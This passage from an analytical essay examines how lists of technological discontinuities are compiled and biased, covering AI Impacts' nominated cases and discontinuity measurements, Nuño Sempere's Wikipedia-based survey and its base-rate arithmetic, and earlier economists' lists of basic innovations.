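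Grace also considers an economic explanation. If every project becomes a little cheaper each year, someone will carry out each one as soon as it is worth the money, so no project will ever be a sudden bargain. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they were extremely powerful and extremely expensive, but Grace points out that nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. Physicists generally thought such weapons were impossible until a few years before the first one was built, and governments spent heavily as soon as they took the idea seriously.

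### Units that keep their meaning

Measuring a technology's progress over decades requires a unit that means the same thing throughout. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, call this the problem of finding invariant units. Electricity is one of the easier cases. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in any year and from any power station, so researchers can compare its cost over time and between technologies.

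Even cost per kilowatt-hour leaves out how clean, safe and available the electricity is. Power companies have spent money on making coal and nuclear plants cleaner and safer, which raised the cost of their electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled over the period that Farmer and Lafond plot, but cost per kilowatt-hour doesn't reflect any improvement in safety that this money bought. It also doesn't reflect that solar power is clean and safe but not available at night.

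Television sets are a much harder case, because a set today is a different product from a set in 1960. Economists therefore adjust prices for quality, usually with hedonic regression. They compare many models on sale at the same time and estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as a larger screen. Then they calculate how the price would have changed if the features had stayed the same.

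For example, suppose a typical set has a 50-centimeter screen and costs $400. Ten years later, a typical set still costs $400, after inflation, but has a 75-centimeter screen. If the regression shows that buyers now pay $150 for the extra 25 centimeters, a 50-centimeter set would cost about $250, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 37.5 percent. If all the improvement came in one year, the adjusted series would drop suddenly while the unadjusted series stayed flat.

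Adjusting for quality requires records of features as well as prices, and such records often don't exist. Farmer and Lafond took most of their figures from an existing collection, the Performance Curve Database. They judged that adjusting all of them would be too much work, and excluding every questionable case would have left them with little data, so they accepted imperfect figures. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) makes the same compromise. It defends unit cost as a widely used proxy for progress, but acknowledges that changes in quality are hard to account for and that prices often have to stand in for costs.

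A metric for a broad function still applies when the product changes. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* extends Koh and Magee's work on information to energy, where a metric such as energy stored per kilogram applies to both a battery and a flywheel. Singh and colleagues, working in the same tradition, use what they call intensive metrics, which do not rise just because a device is bigger. For example, two identical batteries together store twice as much energy as one, but the same amount per kilogram.

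In this approach, the performance Q of a technology in year t follows an exponential curve:

Q(t) = Q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))

Q₀ is performance in the starting year t₀, and k is the rate of improvement. Singh and colleagues report that all the domains in this research behave this way over the long run. AI Impacts' product features jump frequently instead, partly because of the choice of metric. Anyone with enough money can break a size record by building something enormous, but doubling the energy that a kilogram of battery can hold takes more than money.

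Intensive metrics can still jump. The atomic bomb, for example, multiplied explosive power per kilogram thousands of times over. A curve that fits well over fifty years can also hide a sudden rise between two data points. Researchers who use functional metrics still have to choose among them. Barry and colleagues note that the MIT group used 71 metrics for its 28 domains, an average of about 2.5 per domain.

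### Metrics that became famous because they were fast

Metric selection bias is the distortion that comes from choosing a metric because of how it has behaved. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the most famous trend in technology, but it is also very unusual. In Farmer and Lafond's table of 66 technologies, costs fell by about 30 percent a year or more for only five: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. None of the other 61 fell in cost by more than about 12 percent a year.

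Because of regression to the mean, a metric chosen for its exceptional past will usually look less exceptional later, even if technology as a whole is improving as fast as ever. For example, people who argue that technological progress has slowed often point to the slowing of Moore's law, but few of them would have thought of chips as a measure of progress if chips had improved at an ordinary pace.

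The size of the effect depends on how well a technology's past rate of improvement predicts its future rate. Let m be the average rate for all technologies, x the past rate of the chosen one, and r the correlation between past and future rates. If rates have the same average and spread in both periods, and the relationship is linear, the expected future rate is:

m + r(x − m)

Suppose the average technology improves by 7 percent a year and a famous one has improved by 40 percent a year. The famous technology's expected future rate is about 33 percent if r is 0.8 and about 17 percent if r is 0.3. In both cases the expected rate falls for the famous technology but not for the average one.

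For real technologies, r may be fairly high. According to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), rates of improvement differ greatly between domains but are roughly constant over time. Farmer and Lafond also find that long-term cost trends are consistent enough to help with forecasting. The decades of improvement in chips were therefore not just luck, and regression to the mean probably explains only part of any slowdown in Moore's law. Regression to the mean is also only a tendency. Vaccines were famous for past success too, yet their development sped up during the Covid pandemic.

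One objection is that people who believe in a slowdown don't have to rely on Moore's law. They can use broad measures such as gross domestic product (GDP) per head, which nobody picked on the basis of one industry's success. If growth in GDP per head has also slowed, that is separate evidence of a slowdown. The objection is a good one if the question is whether progress as a whole has slowed.

Broad measures such as GDP are much less useful for measuring how often individual technologies jump, because they hide jumps even more than an average for one field does. If an industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy suddenly doubles its output while using the same resources, GDP rises by only about 1 percent. GDP also has problems with units, since statisticians have to adjust it for changes in the quality of televisions and other products.

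### Finding a smooth metric in hindsight

Some critics doubt that any of these measurements can show whether progress was continuous. They argue that with enough archives and variables to choose from, a historian can find a smooth curve behind almost any event. Covid cases rose along a smooth curve in early 2020, but the pandemic still surprised much of the world. European shipbuilders made larger ships little by little, but people in Japan, which had little contact with Europe, did not experience the change as gradual. These critics think the important question is whether a development moved too fast for the people it affected to respond.

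One reply is that a compiler does not have to look for a smooth metric. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, but a compiler can still call it a discontinuity because so much progress took place in a few years. If a compiler does favor smooth metrics, the number of jumps found is a minimum for the true number, provided the compiler has not also picked some metrics because they jump. AI Impacts gives a deliberately silly example of how easy that would be: the number of seltzer deliveries from a particular store to one researcher's street, around the time the researcher's household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer.

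Choosing the metric before looking at the outcome protects better against both kinds of picking. Farmer and Lafond test forecasts in a similar way. They take a date in the past, make a forecast using only the cost data from the years just before it, and compare the forecast with what happened next. Someone compiling cases could likewise check which metrics people were already following before a technology appeared. Grace suggests that smooth measures can help people avoid surprises, but this works only if someone is already following those measures.

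If several metrics remain plausible, the compiler can report the result for each. Readers of a survey that included Whitney's cotton gin could then use the result for output per worker or for cost, depending on their question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly checks its conclusions against four ways of constructing its data.

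## Lists built from nominations

An easy way to find cases for a list of technologies is to ask people for them. An open call can reach specialists the compiler has never met, but the sampling frame is then limited to what respondents happen to remember. AI Impacts built its collection of sudden jumps in technology largely this way between 2015 and 2020. According to Hsu's *Discover* magazine article *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, the project's founders came from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also in Berkeley.

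### How the cases reached the list

In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, Grace (2015) described a new collection of technological jumps and asked readers for more examples. It contained two very large jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than physicists had thought possible). It also had a few smaller or uncertain jumps and many suggestions that nobody had checked.

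That August, AI Impacts offered $50 to $500 for each good example, and guessed that it would pay about $500 for another one as good as nuclear weapons (Grace 2015). It preferred jumps that were worth more than 20 times a normal year's progress, took less than a year, and affected a broad category, such as a whole class of software rather than one version of a program. Entrants had to email a paragraph with sources, and AI Impacts expected the sources to include at least one series of measurements over time. When the offer closed on November 3, 2016, AI Impacts had a large backlog of entries to check.

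These terms affected what could reach the list. The payment rose with the size of the jump, so people had a reason to look for big jumps but none to report steady progress. Asking for a series of measurements also risks documentation bias, because it favors technologies whose progress someone measured at the time.

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions from the bounty, a question on Facebook, another on Quora, personal contacts, and Google image searches for abrupt graphs. Researchers also came across some while investigating others. The image searches selected cases directly by their outcome, since the searcher would have skipped a smooth graph.

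The researchers then took suggestions one at a time and looked for data. If someone had suggested that fishing hooks suddenly became much stronger in 1997, they might have looked for data on the hooks' strength, their cost, or how many fish one hook could catch. They preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. Many suggestions are missing from the results because the researchers found no relevant data, and about fifty remained unexamined or unfinished.

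The project also deliberately excluded some kinds of jump. It avoided metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and metrics nearly identical to one already known to have jumped. It didn't count first appearances either. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, gives the example of the Xootr scooter. The number of Xootrs went from zero to one on the first day of production, a jump equal to infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate, which was zero.

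### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how early an advance arrived. For a trend that had been rising in a straight line, the size in years is:

(new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − (years since the last value)

In the project's example, a trend stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. Subtracting those five years keeps the project from counting delayed progress as a discontinuity. For example, if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

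For exponential trends, the researchers use the past percentage rate of growth instead. A gain of two units a year on 600 is a third of a percent. Growing from 600 to 800 at that rate would take about 86 years, so the same advance would count as an 81-year discontinuity. The shape of the trend makes little difference here because the value rose by only a third, but it matters far more when a value multiplies. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. Nuclear weapons then raised the figure to about 4,500 times. On an exponential trend, explosives doubled in power twice in a thousand years and then eleven times at once, which amounts to roughly 5,600 years of progress. On a linear trend, the same jump would amount to about 3 million years.

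The researchers call a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. To calculate its size, they had to decide what the past trend was. They treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and leaned toward exponential when in doubt. They also chose the period over which to average past progress. When progress seemed to speed up, they waited for the third point of the faster period before starting a new trend, so a single surprising record did not change the rate they used.

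Land speed records show how much the choice of period matters. When the researchers fitted one straight line to all the records, none was more than ten years early, but when they fitted a separate line to each of several periods, they found discontinuities of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

A point can also lie far above a trend that was never clear, so a researcher judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from an established trend. The project calls those that passed "robust", and only 14 of the 39 large discontinuities did. Argon flashes, which produced extremely intense light in 1943, were about 1,000 years ahead of the trend, but Grace did not consider them robust. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than 1,000 years ahead, perhaps only because the researchers knew so little about earlier gins.

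People could reasonably disagree about what counts as a discontinuity. AI Impacts found that five of eight discontinuities in the length of bridge spans would still count if the trend were drawn slightly differently, while Grace considered only one bridge clearly off the trend. Grace also noticed that all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had discontinuities, compared with about half of the twenty trends with a consistent shape. Irregular trends may really jump more often, or researchers may find more jumps when they can't decide which curve to fit.

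### The *Great Eastern*

One of the project's largest discontinuities depends heavily on the choice of curve. When Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* entered the water in 1858, it had roughly six times the volume of its largest rival. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* calculates that it was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage (an old estimate of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in displacement (the ship's weight).

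The researchers had no long series for the world's largest ships, so they used the largest warships of Britain's Royal Navy. They argue that the record for all ships can never be below the navy's, so if the two were nearly level just before the *Great Eastern* in 1858, the record for all ships could not have been rising much faster. The two records were close three years earlier, when the world's largest ship, the passenger liner *Persia*, was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest. The argument would fail if someone had launched a giant civilian ship in those three years, but the researchers know of none.

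Both figures assume that ships had been growing exponentially, but a hyperbola fits the navy's ships better. One divided by the cube of their tonnage falls in a roughly straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. The curve therefore passes every possible tonnage by then, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* was 11 years early in tonnage and 13 in displacement, for which the curve reaches infinity slightly later.

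The hyperbola is weak evidence that the *Great Eastern* was ordinary, because it would have given about 11 years whether the ship was six or sixty times bigger than its rivals. It also failed as a forecast, since about forty years passed before anyone built a longer ship. The exponential trend is a better guide to how unusual the ship was, but 416 years is far too precise because the figure depends so much on the choice of curve. AI Impacts classes the ship as a large, robust discontinuity, a label it would lose under the hyperbola.

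*Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate study by Nuño Sempere, gives a figure of about 40 years for the *Great Eastern*, based on length. The ship was 211 meters long, not quite twice as long as earlier ships. Giant ships stand out less by length than by volume, because doubling a ship's length, width and depth multiplies its volume by eight. Sempere's figure is also the time until a longer ship appeared, in 1899, while AI Impacts' figures measure how long earlier progress would have taken to reach the same length.

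The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure. Its first voyage to America brought in $120,000, but the company had expected $700,000. According to Grace, its cargo holds apparently never filled, and after years of losses the owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables. People remembered the ship because it was enormous, but survivorship bias would normally keep a commercial failure, such as an unprofitable merchant ship of ordinary size, off a list of technologies.

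### The results

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014, updated until 2020) lists ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. The sizes below come from the project's main page.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
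| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
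| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

These ten events account for 14 discontinuities, because the pyramid caused one in each of three height metrics, and the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight each caused discontinuities in two metrics. Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused moderate, robust discontinuities. Another 48 events caused discontinuities that were not robust. Grace expects further checking to change many details, but would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

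Grace's article first gives the number of trends the researchers examined as 37, and later as 38. The percentages show that 38 is correct. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of any kind, which both Grace and AI Impacts report as 53 percent. Twenty is 53 percent of 38, but 54 percent of 37.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. This figure depends on what counts as one case. The 38 trends belong to 21 areas, such as ship size or structure height, and the ten events fall into nine of those areas, or 43 percent. Merging the three areas that concern speed across the Atlantic gives 7 of 19, or 37 percent. Grace also mentions seven trends for which the researchers mostly had only enough data to check a single development. None of the seven had a discontinuity, and excluding them raises the share of trends to 12 of 31, or 39 percent.

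The 32 percent also doesn't refer to a fixed period. AI Impacts examined two years of progress in image recognition but thousands of years of structure heights. It therefore also calculated an annual rate, dividing the number of large, robust discontinuities in each trend by the number of years examined and averaging the results to get 0.001, or 0.1 percent per trend per year. This calculation left out trends for which the researchers had looked at only one development.

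Pooling all the years of all the metrics gives a much lower rate, about 0.02 percent, because it gives long histories more weight than averaging the rates of individual trends does. Suppose one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has one in 5,000 years. Their annual rates are 1 percent and 0.02 percent, which average 0.51 percent, but pooling them gives two jumps in 5,100 years, or about 0.04 percent. AI Impacts warns that the pooled rate depends heavily on how many early millennia with poor data the researchers included.

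On average, large robust discontinuities supplied about 14 percent of a trend's total progress. This share is compatible with an annual rate of 0.1 percent because the jumps are rare but big. For example, if a trend gains one unit a year for 860 years and also makes one jump of 140 units, the jump supplies 14 percent of the 1,000 units gained, at a rate of about 0.1 percent a year. The 14 percent average combines trends that had at least one such jump, where the share was 38 percent, with trends that had none, where it was zero.

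### Which step each percentage describes

The cases passed through a funnel, and the project's percentages all come from its narrow end.

| Step | What remains | Percentages available |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | Unknown number | None |
| Nominated | About 90 suggestions | None |
| Promising enough to pursue, with usable data | At most about 40 suggestions | None |
| Measured | 38 trends in 21 areas | 53% had a discontinuity and 39% had a large one; 0.1% a year and 14% of progress are averages over measured trends |
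| Large and robust | 12 trends, with 14 discontinuities from 10 events | 32% of the measured trends |

The figure of 40 is 90 minus 50. The later steps can't be subtracted this way because the units change. One person might suggest building heights and another the Burj Khalifa, and both lead to the same area, which then supplies several trends. For the same reason, dividing the ten events by the 90 suggestions doesn't give a success rate for nominations. The researchers also never finished about 50 of the suggestions, and they found some discontinuities where nobody had pointed to one.

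A forecaster who says that 32 percent of technologies have jumped is applying to all technologies a figure that describes only those left after three selections. People nominated technologies they thought had jumped, the researchers pursued those that looked most promising, and they dropped many of these for lack of data.

### What the authors claim for the list

AI Impacts warns that it did not select arbitrary trends and offers its results only as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. Grace writes that the 32 percent can at best inform an upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary trend has a large, robust discontinuity somewhere in a stretch of its history.

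The figure is an upper bound only if the search for jumps raised it more than short histories and missing data lowered it. Those limits lower the figure because a trend may have jumped in years that the researchers did not examine. The search probably had the larger effect, given how openly the project looked for jumps, but nobody has measured either effect, and any correction has to estimate both.

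Grace's estimate of how common large discontinuities are has risen. In 2018, when AI Impacts had verified about five discontinuities of more than ten years, it described the base rate of large discontinuities for all technologies as "extremely low". By 2020, Grace thought they were more common than that, though still not very common. Grace had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, because suggestions often turned out not to be discontinuous. Later the project received better suggestions and found many discontinuities without looking for them, so the earlier search had probably been ineffective. More systematic methods also found discontinuities that looked unremarkable by eye, and Grace is unsure how much those matter.

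The project's main defense is that it was looking for examples of discontinuities and the circumstances behind them, not their frequency, which would have been hard to measure because good data are rarely available. A targeted search suits that purpose, but AI Impacts also lists how common large discontinuities are among the questions it most wants to answer, and proposes to use that figure as a baseline for AI. A baseline calculated from nominated cases needs a correction, however carefully the cases were measured.

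Nominated cases are much better evidence about how jumps happen than about how often they happen. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away, fired a small payload inaccurately and needed frequent new barrels. Its makers may have accepted these drawbacks because they wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building, in which case the jump in altitude came partly from a change in demand. The George Washington Bridge had a different context and perhaps a different cause. Its designer relied on a new theory that the weight of a long deck would help to steady it, and left out the stiffening trusses that most long suspension bridges then had.

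The collection also suggests that discontinuities tend to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one sharp change in that rate, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 discovery. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

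Selection can also distort comparisons within the list. Grace points out that one kind of metric may seem to jump more often than another just because outsiders are better at recognizing its jumps.

### Who answers and what they remember

AI Impacts thanks Stephen Jordan, Jesko Zimmermann, Bren Worth, Finan Adamson and unnamed others for responding to the bounty, but does not describe their backgrounds or say how many people replied. Hsu's article brought the offer to general readers of *Discover*. The other channels would mostly have reached people who used English-language websites, many of whom probably already followed discussions about AI. Of the ten large, robust events, all but the pyramid took place in Europe, North America or the Soviet Union. That may reflect where industry was advancing between 1858 and 1987, but a call that reached few people elsewhere would have produced the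 same pattern.

People seem to nominate technologies that were important, whether or not they brought a sudden jump in progress. Someone suggested breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, but other guns of the time already fired about as fast. The researchers examined penicillin because it seemed likely to have transformed the treatment of syphilis. They found no discontinuity in American deaths from the disease, and the fastest fall came slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. An earlier drug worked nearly as well but was much more unpleasant to take. *observed patterns around major technological advancements* also lists the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, among the famous advances that were not discontinuities.

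Grace's impression is that fame and discontinuity are related, but not closely. If so, asking people for discontinuities may raise their share of a list by less than a critic would expect, because many of the answers are merely famous. It would also leave out discontinuities in obscure technologies. In a comment on Grace's article, one reader proposed chromium tanning, a method of making leather, as a notable discontinuity. The suggestion may or may not be right, but the project received it only because someone who knew about leather happened to read the article.

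A compiler could make an open call more informative by asking each person for a technology they know well, before mentioning jumps, and by publishing every answer, with reasons for any exclusions. AI Impacts published a list of the suggestions it left out, which at least lets other researchers examine them. Sempere, who heard about the *Great Eastern* in a Facebook group, noted that a case someone mentions because it is surprising is weak evidence about base rates. Sempere suggested working through Wikipedia's lists of branches of engineering and science instead.

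## Lists taken from encyclopedias and reference books

Encyclopedia editors don't choose technologies for having improved suddenly, so their lists avoid the main fault of nominations. Sempere (2020) took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He expected the list to be mostly random with respect to sudden improvement, so he treated the share that had improved suddenly as a base rate.

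Sempere also dropped AI Impacts' requirement for a series of measurements. He kept every technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it showed a discontinuity. This let him count discontinuities that nobody had measured, but it also made each verdict depend on one person's interpretation of what he read.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

For each technology, Sempere recorded whether it plausibly had a discontinuity and, if so, whether the discontinuity was big, medium or small. His database gives these totals:

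| Plausible discontinuity? | Big | Medium | Small | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Maybe | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Probably not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 50 |

His main figure is that 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent, had big discontinuities. These were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, automobiles, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. The count includes the transistor, although its discontinuity is only a "maybe". Without it, the share is 22 percent. Counting every "yes", whatever its size, gives 38 percent, and adding the "maybes" gives 64 percent. If the 50 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 24 percent would run from about 14 to 37 percent.

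Sempere sets no numerical threshold for "big", and the metric changes from one technology to the next. For aluminium it is price, which fell sharply when two new processes came into use in the 1880s. For automobiles it is how fast Ford could produce them, and for rockets it is efficiency, which a new nozzle raised from 2 to 64 percent. PCR has no earlier trend, because Sempere counts the invention itself as the discontinuity. He rates glass only "medium", yet his notes describe a bottle-making machine of 1905 that made 17,280 bottles in 24 hours with two workers at a time, when six people working by hand made 2,880 in a day. The cost of a gross of bottles fell from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents. A fall of more than 90 percent might well have counted as large under AI Impacts' formula, depending on how fast the cost had been falling before.

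Readers disputed several of the twelve. One, who found 24 percent reasonable as an overall figure, objected that petroleum "took off" around 1850 only in the sense that people used more of it. Use of any better product rises quickly when it replaces a worse one, so a better measure would be how well people could heat their homes or how far they could travel. The same reader questioned the transistor. Sempere dates its jump to the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made today's chips possible, but early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced. Another reader cited William Nordhaus's figures, which show that the number of computations a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate when the MOSFET appeared.

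Two people can also find different jumps in the same history. In cryptography, Sempere chose the one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable when used correctly. A reader preferred the key exchange that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over a monitored line. Cryptography stays in the numerator either way, but the reader's choice might have moved it from medium to big.

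Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them. His notes suggest he may also have missed some, since people tend to miss jumps in fields they know little about. He says he hardly knew automation, chromatography and bladed weapons, and was particularly unsure about oscilloscopes. He gave three of these four a "probably not", though he adds for both chromatography and oscilloscopes that any of several advances could have been a discontinuity. He proposed pooling many people's assessments, which would help with both errors, particularly if some of the assessors knew the fields.

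The list is less random than it looks because its entries mostly come from articles about the history of a single technology. Editors write such an article only if they think the history is worth telling, which favors technologies that succeeded. Famous failures can still appear, such as perpetual motion machines, which do not work. The 50 technologies also include nanotechnology, which in Sempere's opinion had not got started.

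Some of the entries overlap. Rockets and spaceflight have separate entries, as do sound recording and multitrack recording, and the internal combustion engine is listed alongside the automobile, the diesel car and the motorcycle. Radio's big discontinuity is the fall in price when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so it depends on another entry. The 50 entries therefore contain fewer than 50 independent cases, so the interval of 14 to 37 percent is too narrow.

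### From twelve big jumps to four

AI Impacts' category of large, robust discontinuities is stricter than Sempere's category of "big" ones. To compare the two, Sempere assumed that a more thorough investigation would confirm a third of his twelve cases. That gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounds to about 10 percent.

The figure of one third is an assumption, although it is close to the 32 percent that Grace reports for AI Impacts' measured trends. Sempere also thought that the "robust" test excludes many real discontinuities because their data are missing or ambiguous. His example is the fall in book prices after the printing press reached Europe, which AI Impacts does not class as large and robust. He therefore gives a range from 8 percent, if the strict test is right, to 24 percent, if his own judgments are right.

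### How 88 years became 1 percent a year

A forecaster usually wants the chance of a jump in the next few years, but the share of technologies that jumped at some point in their history doesn't provide it. Sempere tried to estimate an annual rate from how long each technology took to reach its first big discontinuity. The average wait for the twelve, counted from the earliest mention of each, was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of roughly 0.1 percent a year. That matches AI Impacts' annual rate, but he distrusted the estimate because a few very long histories dominate the average. His entry for aluminium, for instance, begins in 500 BC, more than two thousand years before anyone refined the metal.

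He then left out printing and started the clock in 1750, around the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, or at the start of the technology if that came later. This leaves eleven waits:

13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years.

They add up to 969 years and average 88, and one jump per 88 years is about 1.1 percent a year.

Five of the eleven technologies are older than 1750, so their waits run from 1750 to the jump. Counting from 1800 instead would shorten each of those five waits by 50 years, lower the average to 65 years and raise the rate to 1.5 percent. Sempere adds other caveats, including that a technology may have to exist for some minimum time before it can jump.

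The average also covers only technologies that had a big discontinuity, and leaves out the 38 that went without one, some of them for centuries. Suppose a doctor follows 50 patients for ten years, and 12 of them fall ill after an average of two years. To estimate a new patient's yearly risk, the doctor has to divide the 12 cases by all the years that all 50 patients spent at risk. Counting only the 12 who fell ill would give one case per two years, or a 50 percent chance of falling ill each year, which is far too high.

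Sempere's database allows a rough version of that calculation. The 38 technologies without a big discontinuity add up to about 8,600 years, counting each one to 2020 from 1750 or from the earliest date he records, whichever is later. Adding the 969 years for the technologies that did jump gives about 9,500 years and eleven jumps, a rate of a little over 0.1 percent a year. That is about a tenth of the rate among the technologies that jumped.

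Sempere's 1 percent annual chance of a large, robust discontinuity applies only to technologies that have one at some point. He gave a technology a 10 percent chance of being in that group and multiplied the two figures to get about 0.1 percent a year, before adjusting the figures for AI. That 0.1 percent suits a technology at the beginning of its history. Each year without a discontinuity makes it more likely that the technology is among the 90 percent that never have one. After 88 years without one, the same assumptions give about 0.04 percent for the following year.

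### Eight shared cases

A researcher from the AI Impacts investigation replied that 4 in 50 seemed reasonable but might be too high. In the researcher's view, Sempere had roughly estimated what share of technologies look like strong candidates for a discontinuity, and AI Impacts had found what share of strong candidates pass when measured. Multiplying these shares is then a sensible way to estimate the share of all technologies that would pass.

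Eight technologies appear on both lists, so the assumed rate of one third can be checked directly. Sempere rated seven of them as big and the other as a medium "maybe". AI Impacts found discontinuities in three, all of them large and robust. Excluding the "maybe", that is 3 in 7, or 43 percent, so the assumed third looks slightly low. At 43 percent, the twelve big cases would give about 5 discontinuities in 50 technologies instead of 4.

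Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to justify changing the figure. If the true rate were 32 percent, a sample of eight would contain exactly two successes 28 percent of the time and exactly three 27 percent of the time. This is correct, but the eight cases also barely support the assumed third, since three successes in eight are compatible with any true rate from about 9 to 76 percent. The eight are also not a random sample of the fifty, since AI Impacts chose to investigate cases that looked promising and had usable data.

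In this check, an informed reader judged from reading that seven technologies had big discontinuities, and researchers with data confirmed three. Some of the other four may have had one on a metric that AI Impacts did not try. But a survey based only on reading probably counts some discontinuities that measurements would not show.

### Broad and narrow entries

The AI Impacts researcher thought the estimate was too high mainly because the categories vary in breadth. Some are as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms, so the rate for individual technologies could be well below the rate for categories.

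Sempere tested this by sorting his 50 entries. He called an entry broad if it had more than one broad subcategory, and otherwise relied on his sense of the field.

| Entries | Number | Big | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 21 | 24% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Narrow | 29 | 24% | 10% | 28% | 38% |

Big discontinuities were about equally common in both groups, with 5 in 21 broad entries and 7 in 29 narrow ones. Medium discontinuities were more common among broad entries, which he thought was somewhat consistent with the researcher's argument. (The recount swaps the ratings of the transistor and the diesel car, but both are narrow, so the totals do not change.) He suggested that the effect might be weak because a broad field attracts more talent and money, but each advance improves the whole field less. For example, improving candles by 1 percent is probably easier than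 improving aviation by 1 percent.

If a broad entry counted as having a big jump whenever any technology within it had one, big jumps should have been much more common among broad entries than narrow ones. With a 24 percent chance for each narrow technology and only five independent technologies in each broad entry, the formula for grouped technologies predicts a big jump in about 75 percent of broad entries, or 16 of the 21. Sempere found big jumps in 5. He most likely judged each field as a whole and ignored jumps that affected only one part of it. If so, the researcher's correction does not apply to his 24 percent figure, but the figure also can't be used as the chance that some part of a field will have a big jump.

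The sorting is also too loose to settle the matter. The narrow group includes radio, television, batteries, submarines and spaceflight, each of which covers many devices, while the broad group includes perpetual motion machines. Candle making is in the narrow group, although Sempere calls it too general a category in a note, almost as general as burning things to produce light. With only 21 broad entries, the comparison could also miss a fairly big difference. If the true rate for broad entries were 40 percent, a sample of this size would still contain five or fewer big jumps about one time in ten.

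### Rival lists of basic innovations

Economists had argued over lists taken from other sources long before this. Some believed that the economy moves in waves of about fifty years, each beginning when a cluster of basic innovations, those that create new industries, reaches the market. Gerhard Mensch argued in *Stalemate in Technology* (1979) that such innovations had clustered in hard times, around the 1820s, the 1880s and the 1930s. Testing this claim also requires a compiled list with a date for every entry, although the claim is about when innovations arrive rather than how large an advance each one makes.

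For the twentieth century, Mensch relied heavily on *The Sources of Invention*, a collection of case histories by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. They compiled it to study whether inventions come from individuals or from corporate laboratories, which did not require cases spread evenly over time. Christopher Freeman, John Clark and Luc Soete criticized both Mensch's choice of cases and his dating of them in *Unemployment and Technical Innovation* (1982). In their view, the clusters that matter to the economy form later, when related innovations spread together.

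Retrospective books are also written too early to tell which recent innovations will turn out to be basic. A count taken from such a book will therefore usually decline toward the end of the period it covers, even if inventors are as productive as ever, and this can make the preceding decades look like a peak.

Jacob van Duijn compiled his own list for *The Long Wave in Economic Life* (1983), and Alfred Kleinknecht used further sources to defend the idea that innovations come in clusters in *Innovation Patterns in Crisis and Prosperity* (1987). Pooling lists gives more cases, but the compiler has to decide whether an innovation that appears in three of them counts once or three times. Counting it three times gives extra weight to the innovations that historians agree on, which are mostly the famous ones.

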